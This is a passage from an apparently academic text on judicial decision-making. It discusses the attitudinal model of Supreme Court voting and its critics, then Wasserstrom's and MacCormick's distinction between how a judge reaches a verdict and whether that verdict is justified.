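They make this claim about only one court. The summer 2003 issue of the political science newsletter *Law and Courts*, which opens with Wahlbeck's *A Letter from the Section Chair* (2003), printed a debate between Segal and Spaeth and four critics. In her introduction, Lee Epstein wrote that the model applies only if judges don't answer to voters or politicians, have no ambition for higher office, and sit on a court of last resort that chooses its own cases. Supreme Court justices hold office for life, no higher court can reverse them, and they pick about a hundred cases a year. Ruth's judge has to take whatever case comes in, and an appeal court can overturn her.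 These conditions explain how a justice could vote by her political values without being punished for it, but showing that she does requires evidence about votes.

### Cases and justices on one scale

A hypothetical court with three justices decides only whether police searches were lawful. We can rate each search from 0 to 100 by how much it intrudes on people. Each justice has an indifference point on this scale, and she finds searches below it lawful and searches above it unlawful. Justice Lind, a liberal, is at 35, Justice Moor is at 60, and Justice Voss, a conservative, is at 90.

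| Search | Position | Lind (35) | Moor (60) | Voss (90) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, with a warrant | 20 | lawful | lawful | lawful | lawful, 3–0 |
| Car, no warrant | 50 | unlawful | lawful | lawful | lawful, 2–1 |
| Home, no warrant | 80 | unlawful | unlawful | lawful | unlawful, 2–1 |

The facts matter in this model. A warrant would move the second case from 50 to 20 and change Lind's vote, although her values would stay the same. The court's membership matters too. If Moor retires and someone at 85 replaces her, the search of the home becomes lawful, although nobody has changed the law. In real research, researchers estimate the positions of cases statistically from how much weight each fact carried in past decisions.

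The facts also make the model harder to interpret. Herbert Kritzer, one of the critics, stresses that Segal and Spaeth call the model complete and adequate only when it includes both attitudes and facts. Segal and Spaeth do not count the facts as legal influences, because facts may matter only by placing the case on the scale. But a warrant matters both to a justice who dislikes intrusive policing and to one applying a legal rule about warrants. If all three justices cared about warrants only because of the rule, the table would look the same. So the model can predict votes very well even if the law has a large effect on them.

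The better evidence for the influence of values is that justices disagree about the same case. They all have the same facts and precedents, so Kritzer accepts that systematic disagreement must come from something about the justices themselves. He adds that this need not be their politics in the ordinary sense, since justices may also differ in how much they think they should defer to earlier decisions or to Congress.

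### Scoring justices from newspapers

A test of the model needs a measure of each justice's values that doesn't come from her votes. If we call Voss a conservative because she votes for the police, those votes can't also be evidence that her values predict how she votes. Segal and Cover (1989), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, avoided this problem by using newspaper editorials. Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1995), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited*, explain the method and extend it to more justices. The researchers used editorials published before the Senate confirmed the nominee, from two liberal papers (the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*) and two conservative ones (the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*), to give each nominee a score from −1 (unanimously conservative) to +1 (unanimously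 liberal).

Segal and Cover compared the scores with the percentage of civil liberties cases, such as those on criminal procedure, civil rights, free speech and privacy, in which each justice took the liberal side. For justices appointed between 1953 and 1988, the correlation was 0.80, where 1 means that votes rise with scores in a perfect straight line and 0 means no linear relation. Marshall, for example, scored +1 and voted liberally about 81% of the time, while Antonin Scalia scored −1 and did so about 30% of the time. This is strong evidence that justices' politics and votes are related, because the editors wrote before the nominees had voted on the Court.

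The scores predict votes much less well for the eleven justices whom Presidents Roosevelt and Truman appointed. For this group, Segal and colleagues found correlations of only 0.47 for civil liberties and 0.31 for economic cases. Robert Jackson had a perfect liberal score but voted liberally in only 40% of civil liberties cases. William Douglas had a middling score of 0.46 and voted liberally in 88%. Without these two, the civil liberties correlation rises to 0.72, but it is easy to improve a correlation by removing the worst misses after seeing them. A better defence of the model is that the editorials were a poor guide in those years. They were mostly about economics, and Jackson's score rested largely on two statements about his loyalty to Roosevelt's New Deal. The weak correlations may therefore be due to the measure, the model, or both.

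Each justice also counts as a single data point, with all of her votes over many years averaged into one percentage. The correlation can predict that Marshall will vote liberally more often than Scalia, but not how either will vote in a particular case. Epstein and Mershon (1996) audited the scores in *Measuring Political Preferences* and advised other researchers to use them only as their inventors had, for vote totals in civil liberties cases.

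In their revised book, Segal and Spaeth reported a correlation of 0.76 for civil liberties cases from 1953 to 1999. Howard Gillman complained that this was nearly all of the book's evidence about final votes, and that civil liberties are what liberals and conservatives disagree about most. He pointed to other results in the book that fit the model badly. For example, when the Rehnquist Court reviewed the actions of federal agencies, nearly all the justices supported the agency at least half the time, whether its action was liberal or conservative.

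Segal and Spaeth answered by repeating the calculation for nearly all of the Court's decisions since 1953, more than 5,700 of them. The correlation fell only from 0.758 to 0.757, but the slope, given in a note to their reply, fell from 23.5 to 18.0. A justice one point further to the liberal side on the scale casts a liberal vote about 18 percentage points more often over the whole docket, compared with 23.5 in civil liberties cases. The whole docket includes the civil liberties cases, so the effect in the remaining cases must be smaller still. Both sides are therefore partly right, because politics predicts which justices are more liberal than others across the docket but makes less difference outside the cases Gillman had in mind.

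Gillman also objected that Spaeth himself decided which votes to label liberal. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which settled a presidential election, the majority read the right to equal protection broadly, as liberals usually do, but the ruling benefited the Republican candidate. Spaeth labelled the result conservative. Segal and Spaeth replied that checks of the labels for two earlier periods had found three errors in all. Such checks can't show which label a case like *Bush v. Gore* should have, but a few doubtful labels could hardly produce a correlation of 0.76.

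### Dissenters and forecasters

The influence of precedent is hard to test because a justice who follows a precedent may simply agree with it. In *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (1999), Spaeth and Segal looked only at justices who had dissented from a decision and later voted in cases where it was the precedent. Suppose Lind dissents when her court allows the search of a car without a warrant, and a very similar search comes up the next year. If she respects precedent, she should now vote for the police. Spaeth and Segal found that real dissenters kept to their original view in roughly nine votes out of ten.

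This is clear evidence that losing a vote rarely changes how a justice votes afterwards, but weaker evidence that politics is the reason. If Lind were convinced that her colleagues misread the Constitution when they allowed such searches, she would keep dissenting even if she liked the police. Kritzer adds that the Court seldom returns to the same issue in the same form, and that a precedent is least likely to survive when the Court directly revisits its issue. So the cases in which Lind would have followed a precedent may never reach her.

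In a more public test, *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim and colleagues, 2004) collected predictions for every case in the term that began in October 2002, before the justices heard argument. Legal experts in the field, who could read whatever they liked, made one set of predictions. A statistical model made the other from six general features of each case, such as the issue area, the kinds of parties, and whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal or conservative direction. The model did not use the legal arguments, but it correctly predicted 75% of the results, while the experts got 59% right.

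The model and the experts predicted individual votes about equally well, at 67% and 68%. The model used only six crude facts, but it did better on results because it more accurately predicted the votes of Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy, who were in the middle and often decided the case. The contest doesn't test the attitudinal model alone, though, because the forecasters had fitted the statistical model to each justice's past votes, so its predictions could reflect any stable habit, legal or political. The Court also reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so someone who guessed reversal every time would have done well too.

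### Unanimous decisions and hard cases

The justices often vote unanimously, which is odd if they vote according to their politics and their politics differ. The attitudinal model's explanation is that the facts in these cases are extreme, as in the first row of the table, where a search at 20 is below every justice's indifference point. Kritzer, who had examined unanimous decisions, found this very hard to believe. He suggested that if liberals and conservatives reach the same result, perhaps the law led them to it. Segal and Spaeth replied that they didn't know whether something else was going on, but that without evidence for it they would keep their theory. The question remains open because extreme facts and a clear rule would produce the same 3–0 vote. The attitudinal explanation would be more convincing if researchers could show that unanimous cases have extreme facts, using a scale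 fixed without looking at the votes.

Some alliances also look strange under the model. Stefanie Lindquist notes that between 1986 and 1991 Marshall joined nine of Scalia's separate opinions, although the two should be at opposite ends of the scale. Segal and Spaeth think a justice will naturally have different positions on different issues. By their account, Douglas may have been the most liberal justice in the Court's history, yet he was more conservative than any colleague on straightforward readings of the tax code. That seems true, but each extra scale makes the model easier to fit to past votes, so researchers have to specify in advance which scale a new case belongs on.

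Another objection is that the Supreme Court hears a very unusual sample of cases. *Revisiting the Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, argues that a modern case almost never reaches the Court unless the law is seriously unclear, so it is unsurprising that politics drives the votes. Segal and Spaeth can accept this, since control over the docket is one of the model's conditions. But then their results can't support the popular conclusion that judges in general vote their politics. If Ruth's contract had named market stalls, a liberal and a conservative judge would probably both have ruled for Paul, and the case would never have reached the Supreme Court.

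The same post points out that what a justice wants the law to allow may differ from what he wants people to do. Scalia and Clarence Thomas presumably thought abortion should be illegal, but their legal views would have let each state decide. A model based only on their attitudes toward abortion would predict votes they did not cast.

### Lower courts

Judges below the Supreme Court meet fewer of the model's conditions, and politics seems to matter less to their votes. Gillman cites figures from Harry Edwards, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington. From 1995 to 1997, only 2% to 3% of all that court's cases had a dissent, as did 11% to 13% of those with a published opinion. Only 47 of the 94 dissents divided judges appointed by presidents of different parties. Edwards took this as strong evidence that judges agree about the law. Agreement may be part of the explanation, but a judge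 with a heavy workload can also decide that a dissent isn't worth writing.

Segal and Spaeth see no reason to expect the model to work outside the U.S. Supreme Court, since nobody criticises a theory of presidents for failing to explain governors. That is a fair answer, as long as people who cite the model remember that it covers only that court's nine justices.

An appeal judge's party can be partly predicted from the opinions they write. Lu and Chen (2025), in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, collected 318,474 opinions from the federal circuit courts between 1891 and 2013 and trained a program to predict the author's political affiliation from the wording or from the earlier decisions the author cited. These courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges of both parties should see a similar mix. Citations predicted party only weakly, and this stayed steady over the period. Wording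 was a better predictor and became more accurate over time. Both predicted party less well when the panel included judges from both parties.

Lu and Chen treat this as evidence of motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments more convincing when they support the conclusion one wants. The pattern on mixed panels fits that explanation, since a judge may write more carefully if a colleague from the other party will check her draft. But a Republican and a Democrat who had each thought the law through honestly could also use different words, so partisan language shows that politics entered the reasoning without showing that it distorted it.

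### Votes and opinions

The attitudinal model assumes that a justice votes for what she sincerely prefers. She might instead vote strategically, accepting a result or a rule she likes less to avoid something worse. James Spriggs argues that the model does not account for this because it covers only which side wins. Justices also care about the rule in the opinion, since everyone else will have to follow it, and they bargain over its wording. In research with two colleagues, Spriggs found that whether a justice joins the majority's opinion or writes separately depends partly on the size of the majority and the complexity of the case.

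Segal and Spaeth answer with the case of Allan Bakke, who sued for admission to a medical school that reserved places for minority students. A justice could vote to admit him on the ground that a school may never consider race, or that it may consider race but not in this way. They admit that their method doesn't capture this difference, and say that a model is supposed to simplify. They had also tested whether justices vote differently when Congress might overturn their decisions, and found no such effect.

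Spriggs agrees that the model works well for predicting who wins, because justices mostly bargain with colleagues on their own side. The disagreement is about how much that matters. Segal and Spaeth themselves describe the opinion as the core of the Court's policymaking, and the next medical school or baker needs to know the rule it sets. The attitudinal model best explains who wins, which is the part of the decision that matters most to the two parties.

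### Whether doctrine changes votes

Law professors generally believe that law constrains the justices, but most political scientists don't, according to *Attitudes About Attitudes*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. In *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making* (2002), Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer tested this directly by checking whether votes change when the legal rules do. They define a jurisprudential regime as a framework, set up by the Court in a leading case, that establishes which facts the justices and everyone else should look at. They found that the facts that influenced votes in free speech cases changed when the regime changed.

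Kritzer then applied the idea to police searches, Segal's own speciality. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Court dropped a strict two-part test for tips from informants and told judges to look at all the circumstances together. Before *Gates*, a lower court's finding that the police had good grounds for a search had no measurable effect on the justices' votes, but afterwards it made them more likely to uphold the search. The kind of place the police had searched also mattered less after *Gates*, as one might expect if justices had stopped applying separate tests.

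Segal and Spaeth replied that these might just as well be "attitudinal regimes". O'Connor had recently replaced a less conservative justice, and a more conservative Court would both write *Gates* and uphold more searches. Kritzer's results held up when he counted only justices who were on the Court in 1983 and 1984, which partly answers this objection. But *Gates* was about informants and did not require the justices to trust lower courts more, so the new rule is only loosely linked to the new pattern. Segal and Spaeth also warned that if the Court was drifting steadily in one direction, almost any dividing date would show a before-and-after difference.

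Jeffrey Lax and Kelly Rader raised a related statistical objection in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2010). The usual test treats the nine votes in a case as nine independent pieces of evidence. But an unusual feature of a case, such as a shocking search, pushes all nine justices the same way, so the votes provide much less evidence than they appear to. When Lax and Rader randomly shuffled cases between "before" and "after", so that no real change could separate the groups, the usual test still detected a change far too often. With a corrected test, little of the evidence for regimes remained. This removes most of the reason for thinking that Richards and Kritzer had found an effect of doctrine, though it doesn't show that doctrine has no effect.

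Segal and Spaeth had proposed a stricter test themselves, which was to check whether a justice who opposed a new legal standard starts giving it weight once the Court has adopted it. Her politics can't easily explain such a change. Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman found another way to separate law from politics in *Does Legal Doctrine Matter?* (2008). Presidents and members of Congress often take positions on the cases the Court decides, and nobody expects them to follow precedent. Bailey and Maltzman used these positions to place politicians and justices on one political scale, then checked whether the justices departed from it when a legal principle favored a different outcome. Many did, some giving weight to precedent and some to the wishes of Congress, in amounts that varied from justice to justice.

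Politicians have to please voters, so their statements are an imperfect guide to what a justice free of legal duties would do. Even so, this seems to be the best evidence in the dispute, because it measures politics and law separately. It suggests that politics explains a large share of the votes and that law explains a smaller share, which varies by justice. Segal and Spaeth say they would count a legal model as useful if legal factors significantly influenced decisions, even without determining them. By that standard, the legal model still seems somewhat useful.

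### Predicting one judge at a time

Researchers have recently dropped the political scale and used programs to learn each judge's habits. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, did this for French appeal court rulings on where children live after their parents separate. He chose these cases because the French code lists factors a judge may consider but doesn't say how to weigh them. Giving the same file to several judges would have been better, but he thought it impractical to recruit them. Researchers have, however, given US federal judges a mock war-crimes appeal.

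Zambrano had 18,937 rulings, one for each child. A language model turned the text of each case into a list of features, and simpler programs used these to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. He trained a "specialist" program for each of the thirteen presiding judges with the most rulings, and a "generalist" on the other judges' 11,975 rulings. French law makes it a crime to profile judges by name, so he replaced their names with random words such as Anatole and Gargote. He scored the programs with F1, a measure that combines how often a predicted outcome is right with the share of real instances the program finds. The best specialists reached 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the generalist. Each specialist was trained on at most 824 rulings, and what it learned about one judge did not carry over to others.

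If judges were interchangeable, the program trained on far more examples should have predicted better. But most of the thirteen judges sat in a single city, so a specialist program may partly have learned what families or local lawyers in Grenoble are like. The features also come from the courts' own decisions, where the judge's view may already have shaped the facts, as Frank argued about witnesses. If a judge who favours the mother describes the father as unreliable, a program that reads the description will predict the result very well.

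Like the evidence from the New York magistrates, the study therefore supports the broad realist claim that it matters who decides. It does so in an area of law where judges have unusual freedom. It doesn't show whether these judges' habits are political. Anatole could be a conservative, or could just dislike sending children back and forth between two homes.

### The same vote by different routes

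People often mention the attitudinal model and the hunch theory together, and both give reason to doubt that a judge's opinion explains her verdict. Either could be true without the other, because Hutcheson described when the verdict comes to a judge, while Segal and Spaeth predict what it will be. Hutcheson would be right and the attitudinal model would fail if judges reached their verdicts through hunches that had nothing to do with politics. A judge's politics could also predict all her votes without her ever having a hunch.

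Justice Voss, for example, votes to allow the search of a home without a warrant. Perhaps she felt at once that the police should win and looked for precedents later. Richard Posner, a longtime federal appeals judge, described something like this in a 2017 interview that Lu and Chen quote. He would first ask what a sensible resolution would be ("forget about the law"), and only then check whether a Supreme Court precedent stood in the way. Or perhaps Voss had no view until she worked through the constitutional text, using a theory of interpretation that had appealed to her as a student because she was already a conservative. Or she may know that the search was illegal and be lying to help the police.

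Gillman thinks the difference between the last two matters a great deal. In his view, a judge who sincerely reads the law in light of her politics is still trying to apply it, which is compatible with the rule of law. He thinks the majority in *Bush v. Gore* probably did not believe its own opinion, and he objects to Segal and Spaeth using the case as a typical example of judging. Segal and Spaeth say they are agnostic about motivated reasoning because they don't see how anyone could prove a claim about it false. Voting records don't help, since Voss's would be identical whether she was sincere or lying.

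## Wasserstrom: how a verdict is reached and whether it is justified

In 1961 the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued that we can find out whether a verdict is justified without knowing how the judge reached it. If he was right, we can't tell from Voss's hunches and politics whether her vote was justified. Philosophers of science had been making a similar distinction since the 1930s.

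### Finding a theorem and publishing it

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the phrases "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He wanted to separate epistemology, the theory of knowledge, from psychology. Actual thinking is vague and jumps about, and even a great scientist may skip many steps that a complete argument would need. So no theory can be both logically complete and an exact description of how someone thinks.

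Reichenbach left the study of how people actually think to psychologists. Epistemologists were to study a "rational reconstruction", a series of justifiable steps that starts and ends where the thinker did but replaces the steps in between. A mathematician, for example, may find a theorem by trial and error and then publish an orderly proof. Reichenbach thought it was never fair to object to such a reconstruction on the grounds that nobody had actually thought that way. The term came from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and Richardson (2006) describes how much Reichenbach relied on him here.

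He required the reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking, however, so a respectable argument for the same conclusion was not enough. He believed people who read one of their own thoughts reconstructed this way feel they understand it for the first time. This standard is stricter than the one Hutcheson set for his patent opinion. A rationalisation can start and end in the right places without expressing anything the thinker had in mind.

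Philosophers have since used Reichenbach's terms in several ways. Many now take the distinction to be between describing how someone came to accept a claim and evaluating whether the claim is justified. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues from a close reading that Reichenbach meant something else. On this reading, the context of justification was where philosophers describe a scientist's argument in its reconstructed form, which can contain logical errors. Reichenbach treated criticising the argument as a further task, outside both contexts. The distinction Karl Popper drew earlier, in 1934, between questions of fact and questions of validity is closer to the modern usage.

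We can ask how a judge reached her verdict, what argument her opinion contains, and whether that argument is good. Wasserstrom's "justification" is mainly about the third question. But he also treated the opinion as a report of how the judge justified her verdict, so his readers can easily confuse the second question with the third.

### The argument of 1961

Wasserstrom (1961), in *The Judicial Decision*, wanted to settle the quarrel between the realists and the people they attacked. His argument, which Anderson (1992), in *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making*, sets out with long quotations, has roughly these steps:

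1. How a judge reached a verdict is one question, and whether the verdict is justified is another.
2. Realists such as Hutcheson and Frank described how judges reach verdicts.
3. Formalists, properly understood, describe how judges justify verdicts, by deriving them from legal rules and giving good reasons for the rules.
4. A true answer to one of these questions does not refute an answer to the other.
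5. So the realists could be right about hunches without the formalists being wrong about justification.

Wasserstrom uses an example from science to argue that how a verdict is reached and whether it is justified are separate questions. A scientist announces a vaccine that is supposed to give complete immunity to cancer. He says he chose the formula by writing 1,000 possible chemical combinations on pieces of paper, putting them in a big hat and pulling one out at random. This is a ridiculous way to look for a vaccine, but it doesn't show that the vaccine fails. People would have to test the vaccine to find out whether it works, and the test would be the same if the scientist had spent thirty years deriving the formula from theory.

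Wasserstrom described three connections between searching for a conclusion and testing it. First, people can do either one haphazardly or by a regular method, and he reserved the terms "logic of discovery" and "logic of justification" for regular methods. Second, the method of justification can guide the search, and it supplies the standards for judging both the conclusions and the way people look for them. For example, if we drew a thousand formulas from the hat and none of them worked, we would stop using the hat. Third, the same person usually does both the searching and the testing, because nobody should act on a conclusion before testing it.

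Wasserstrom's judge may get her verdict from anywhere, but she may not announce it until she can justify it. Frank's judge also gives up a conclusion that she can't support, and Wasserstrom said that his own account of justification matches Frank's account of how a judge checks a decision. Anderson complains that Wasserstrom still makes Frank look cruder than he was, because he treats the judge's personality as the only source of hunches, while Frank also listed legal rules. The complaint seems fair, though Wasserstrom's argument would work equally well against an accurate account of Frank's view.

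Wasserstrom's description of the formalists is more doubtful as history. He abandons the idea the realists were attacking, that judges reach verdicts by deduction, and instead defends a claim about what a judge must be able to show. He suggests that formalists had been making this claim all along, and perhaps some had. Its truth doesn't depend on who first made it, and it is more interesting to defend than the claim about deduction.

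The claim that the realists described only how judges reach verdicts has a bigger problem, because Holmes's remark that any conclusion can have a logical form is about justification. If the butcher and the barber give Ruth's judge equally good arguments for both sides, she has a problem even if she never has a hunch. Wasserstrom answers that Holmes and others confused whether an argument is valid with whether there are good reasons to believe its premises. A judge can't choose between "a market stall counts as a bakery" and "a market stall does not count" by deduction alone, but the choice need not be arbitrary, because there may be better reasons for one than for the other. He is right, so he has to explain what a good reason for a legal rule would be.

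### Precedent, equity and the two-level procedure

Wasserstrom considers three ways a court might justify a verdict. Under the procedure of precedent, the court shows that the verdict follows from a rule that courts already use. Under equity, the court shows that the verdict is the just one for these parties in this dispute. He does not mean the historical branch of English law also called equity. He finds both procedures deficient and proposes a third, which has two levels. The judge must show that the verdict is "formally deducible from some legal rule". She must also show that the rule is desirable and that the court can defend introducing it into the legal system.

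We need to change Ruth's case slightly to see how the procedures differ. Suppose that the butcher and the barber never went to court, and that the only precedent is fifty years old. In that case, a cheesemaker sold his shop, promised not to open another, and went on selling cheese from a stall at the fair. He won because the court held that a stall is not a shop. Suppose also that Paul borrowed heavily to buy the bakery and is close to ruin, while Ruth bakes mostly for pleasure.

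A judge who uses precedent applies the cheesemaker's rule, whether or not it was ever a good one, and Ruth keeps her stall. A judge who uses equity looks at the two people in front of her and decides for Paul, because he would lose his livelihood and Ruth would lose a hobby. If Ruth were the one close to ruin, the same judge would decide for Ruth.

A judge who uses the two-level procedure compares rules. Under a broad rule, a promise not to open a shop covers selling the same goods to the same customers by any means. Buyers could pay a full price for a business without worrying that the seller will take the customers back. Under the cheesemaker's narrow rule, buyers would have to offer less or pay a lawyer to list stalls, vans and doorstep deliveries in the contract. Under a third rule, the promise would bind sellers unless they later needed the money. No buyer can know whether a seller will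 need it, so this rule might lower the price of every small shop, and it would hurt poor sellers too. If the judge concludes that the broad rule is best, she adopts it, and the verdict for Paul follows by deduction.

| Version of the case | Precedent | Equity | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule allows stalls, Paul close to ruin | Ruth wins | Paul wins | Paul wins |
| Old rule allows stalls, Ruth close to ruin | Ruth wins | Ruth wins | Paul wins |
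| Old rule forbids stalls, Ruth close to ruin | Paul wins | Ruth wins | Paul wins |

The last column stays the same only because we assumed that the judge prefers the broad rule, and she might not. Ruth may have known about the cheesemaker when she signed, and accepted a lower price because she expected to keep a stall. Adopting the broad rule now would take away something Ruth had bargained for, and other sellers may have made similar plans. The two-level judge has to count this loss as a consequence of introducing the rule, but Wasserstrom's procedure doesn't specify how much weight to give it against the benefit to future buyers.

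The procedure comes from a dispute in moral philosophy. Utilitarians think we should judge conduct by how much happiness it produces. "Extreme" (now usually "act") utilitarians apply this test to each act separately, while "restricted" (now usually "rule") utilitarians apply it to rules and then judge each act by those rules. Wasserstrom wanted judges to reason like restricted utilitarians.

He illustrated the difference with the case of a friend who has left a gun with you, which you promised to return whenever he asked. The friend has talked several times about killing himself, and now, particularly despondent, he demands the gun back. An extreme utilitarian could refuse, because the likely suicide would be far worse than a broken promise. A restricted utilitarian seems obliged to return it, because "always keep your promises" is a good rule. Wasserstrom replied that a careful restricted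 utilitarian would see that a better rule makes an exception when keeping the promise would very probably lead to an immediate death.

This gives the right answer, but it also shows how easily the procedure can become the one he rejected. If the judge may write an exception whenever a rule gives a bad result, she can add "unless the seller is a widow who bakes on Saturdays" and decide for Ruth on Ruth's circumstances alone. The natural reply is that she has to defend the exception for everyone it covers, including people who aren't in court. That requirement would exclude the exception for the widow who bakes on Saturdays, because nobody can explain why Saturday matters. It is much less clear whether it would exclude an exception for sellers in serious need, which covers many people and has some reasons in its favor.

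### Why a hunch is not a justification

Wasserstrom doesn't accept that a judge's strong sense of what is just can itself justify her verdict, as a judge who practised equity could claim. He counts hunches and intuitions, like the hat, as part of discovery, and says that a court must test the verdict they suggest before it can bind anyone. If Ruth's judge tells her "I felt that Paul should win", Ruth learns how the judge reached the verdict, but not why she should close her stall. If that feeling were enough to justify the verdict, another judge's opposite feeling would be enough to justify the opposite verdict.

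Judges can still use hunches on Wasserstrom's view. A method of reaching verdicts is good if the verdicts it suggests usually pass the test, and Hutcheson's judge, who reads the whole file and waits for a flash, is following a more promising method than drawing lots. Suppose we had checked a hundred of a judge's hunches and found good legal reasons for ninety-five of them. Her next hunch would then be evidence that good reasons exist, much as an experienced doctor's worry about a patient is evidence of illness. Ruth would still be entitled to hear the reasons, since the hunch in her case might be one of the few without good ones. No one has shown that any judge has such a record.

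### What the reply leaves standing

Wasserstrom's reply refutes the popular inference that if judges decide by hunch and write their reasons afterwards, the reasons are worthless. A critic who knows only that a verdict began as a hunch hasn't shown that it is unjustified. To show that, the critic has to find something wrong with the rule, the facts or how the rule was applied to the facts.

Wasserstrom's distinction does not show that legal rules lead to a single result. Two honest judges could both complete the two-level procedure in Ruth's case, one choosing the broad rule and the other the cheesemaker's, because they disagree about how much weight to give to people who relied on the old decision. If both verdicts are justified, something other than justification explains why Ruth got one and not the other, and it could well be the judge's politics. Segal and Spaeth's correlations would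 be the same even if every justice could justify every vote.

The reply also doesn't ensure that published reasons are sincere. Suppose Paul bribes the judge and she writes an excellent opinion in his favour. The vaccine example implies that we should assess her argument as we would anyone else's, and it may be sound. People would still remove her from office and give Ruth a new hearing, partly because outsiders can rarely test an opinion as thoroughly as they can test a vaccine. They rely on the judge to have weighed the evidence fairly, and a bribe removes their reason for relying on her.

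*Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014) gives the example of someone who flips a coin, concludes that it is raining, and happens to be right. The belief is true, but the person was not justified in holding it. Similarly, a judge can give a verdict that agrees with the law without having good grounds for it. We should therefore separate whether good reasons for a verdict exist from whether the judge had them. Wasserstrom requires both, since his judge must do the testing before she rules, but the vaccine example illustrates only the existence of good reasons.

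Legal philosophers disagree about how much the judge's own grounds matter. According to Silveira, Joseph Raz thought that what matters about a legal norm is that people do what it requires, even by chance, while Ronald Dworkin thought that in very hard cases we should ask whether the person deciding did so responsibly. Silveira adds that Dworkin gives little help in finding this out. Raz's position is plausible for a driver who stays under the speed limit because her car is slow, but harder to accept for a judge. The losing party is supposed to get a hearing, and a judge who reached the lawful result by chance did not give Ruth one.

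### Two early reviews

*The Judicial Decision* (1961) is a short, friendly notice in the *Review of Metaphysics*, signed S. M. W. The reviewer explained that the two-level procedure resembles precedent in requiring a rule and equity in making justice directly relevant to every decision. The reviewer also reported Wasserstrom's frank admission that this improvement made the procedure imprecise "at certain crucial points".

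Allen (1962), in a longer review also titled *The Judicial Decision*, was much less satisfied. Layman Allen taught law at Yale and wanted lawyers to learn modern logic, but he suspected that the deductive step in a court decision is trivial. A judge has to decide which of the alleged events happened, describe them in the language of the rules, select a rule, and interpret it. In Ruth's case, she must decide whether to believe Paul's cousin, whether to call the stall a "bakery", whether to use a rule about sellers or one about employees, and what "open" means. The deduction then takes one line. Allen granted that Wasserstrom's requirements leave room for these choices, but complained that they don't show where the choices are. He thought that a careless judge who had completed a neat deduction might not notice she had made any.

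Allen used the gun to make the same point. He wrote that if only a careful restricted utilitarian would avoid handing a gun to a suicidal friend, we should hope that few judges are careless ones. This is a little unfair, because careless extreme utilitarians would also do terrible things, and they wouldn't have a rule to slow them down. His point about where judges exercise discretion is more serious. Wasserstrom's requirement that the rule be desirable covers the selection of the rule and much of its interpretation, but not the finding of facts, so a judge who wrongly disbelieves the cousin can satisfy both levels of the procedure and still give the wrong verdict.

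Allen also asked which system of logic Wasserstrom had in mind. He imagined someone who accepts that lawyers either use mathematical logic or reason intuitively, and that they don't use mathematical logic. It seems to follow that they reason intuitively. Allen then added a third claim, that it is false that if lawyers use mathematical logic, they reason intuitively. In standard textbook logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The third claim therefore means that lawyers use mathematical logic and do not reason intuitively, so the opposite conclusion follows too. The claims now contradict each other, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. At the time, some logicians were designing systems that would block such results. The puzzle does little to weaken Wasserstrom's position, because the argument for Paul needs only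 a simple syllogism, and the rival systems agree about that.

His other complaint was that the book compares the two-level procedure with a view realists didn't hold, that a judge should consult her intuition alone and ignore everyone outside the courtroom. Realists thought that logic and rules play a fairly small part and that the effect on the parties matters. A judge could, for instance, start from the hardship to Ruth, look at the precedents, consider future buyers, and never state a general rule. Wasserstrom's objections to pure intuition don't apply to her. He would have to argue that she should state a rule anyway, perhaps because the next baker needs one.

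### MacCormick's version

The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick adopted the distinction in *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978). He wrote that what prompts a judge to favour one side is a different matter from whether good reasons favour that side. His example was Archimedes, who had his insight when the bath overflowed and then had to find out whether it was true. MacCormick thought that in court the lawyers' arguments correspond to the insight, and the judge tests them.

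MacCormick divided the testing into two kinds. In "first-order" justification, the judge deduces a verdict from a rule and the proven facts. He accepted the realists' point that she may be able to do this for either side, so he added "second-order" justification, in which she chooses between the rival rulings. She has to state each ruling as one she would apply to every similar case. Then she asks whether it makes sense in the legal system, meaning it is consistent and coherent with the rest of the law, and in the world, meaning its consequences are acceptable.

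This is close to Wasserstrom's two levels, but MacCormick makes the fit with existing law a separate test. In the original version of Ruth's case, where the precedents include the butcher's van, a ruling that market stalls are harmless would fit poorly with a ruling that vans are not. MacCormick's judge must count that against the stall ruling, even if she thinks the narrow rule would have slightly better consequences.

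MacCormick modelled these tests on Popper's account of science, in which researchers set rival hypotheses against each other and reject those that fail. A ruling's consequences correspond to experimental evidence. But a scientist doesn't control the result of her experiment, so it can contradict a hypothesis she favours. A judge who favours a ruling also predicts its consequences and decides whether they are acceptable, usually before any have happened. This makes the legal test easier to pass by wishful thinking, and its value depends partly on other people, such as appeal judges, repeating it.

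Anderson thinks politics helps explain why the distinction between reaching and justifying a verdict appealed to MacCormick, who wanted to limit judges' discretion and keep lawmaking with the legislature. Hunches seem to threaten both aims, and an independent process of justification seems to offer a way to control them. Anderson asks whether theorists who draw the distinction so sharply are studying how judges think or solving a political problem. This is a good objection to the belief, often held alongside Wasserstrom's argument, that reaching a verdict must be irrational. It doesn't count against the argument itself, which concerns what judges ought to be able to show. That argument would be the same if the scientist with the hat had reasoned carefully instead of acting irrationally.

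### Justification without deduction

Wasserstrom and MacCormick both require the verdict to follow from a rule. Wellman (1985), in *Practical Reasoning and Judicial Justification*, agrees with them that a judge's mental steps are separate from the validity of her arguments, but he denies that valid arguments for a verdict are deductions. He also rejects the main alternative, that judges justify verdicts by analogy with earlier cases. He thinks they use practical reasoning, which goes from ends to means. The judge might start from the aim that people who buy a business should get the customers they paid for, observe that closing the stall would achieve this, and conclude that Ruth should close it.

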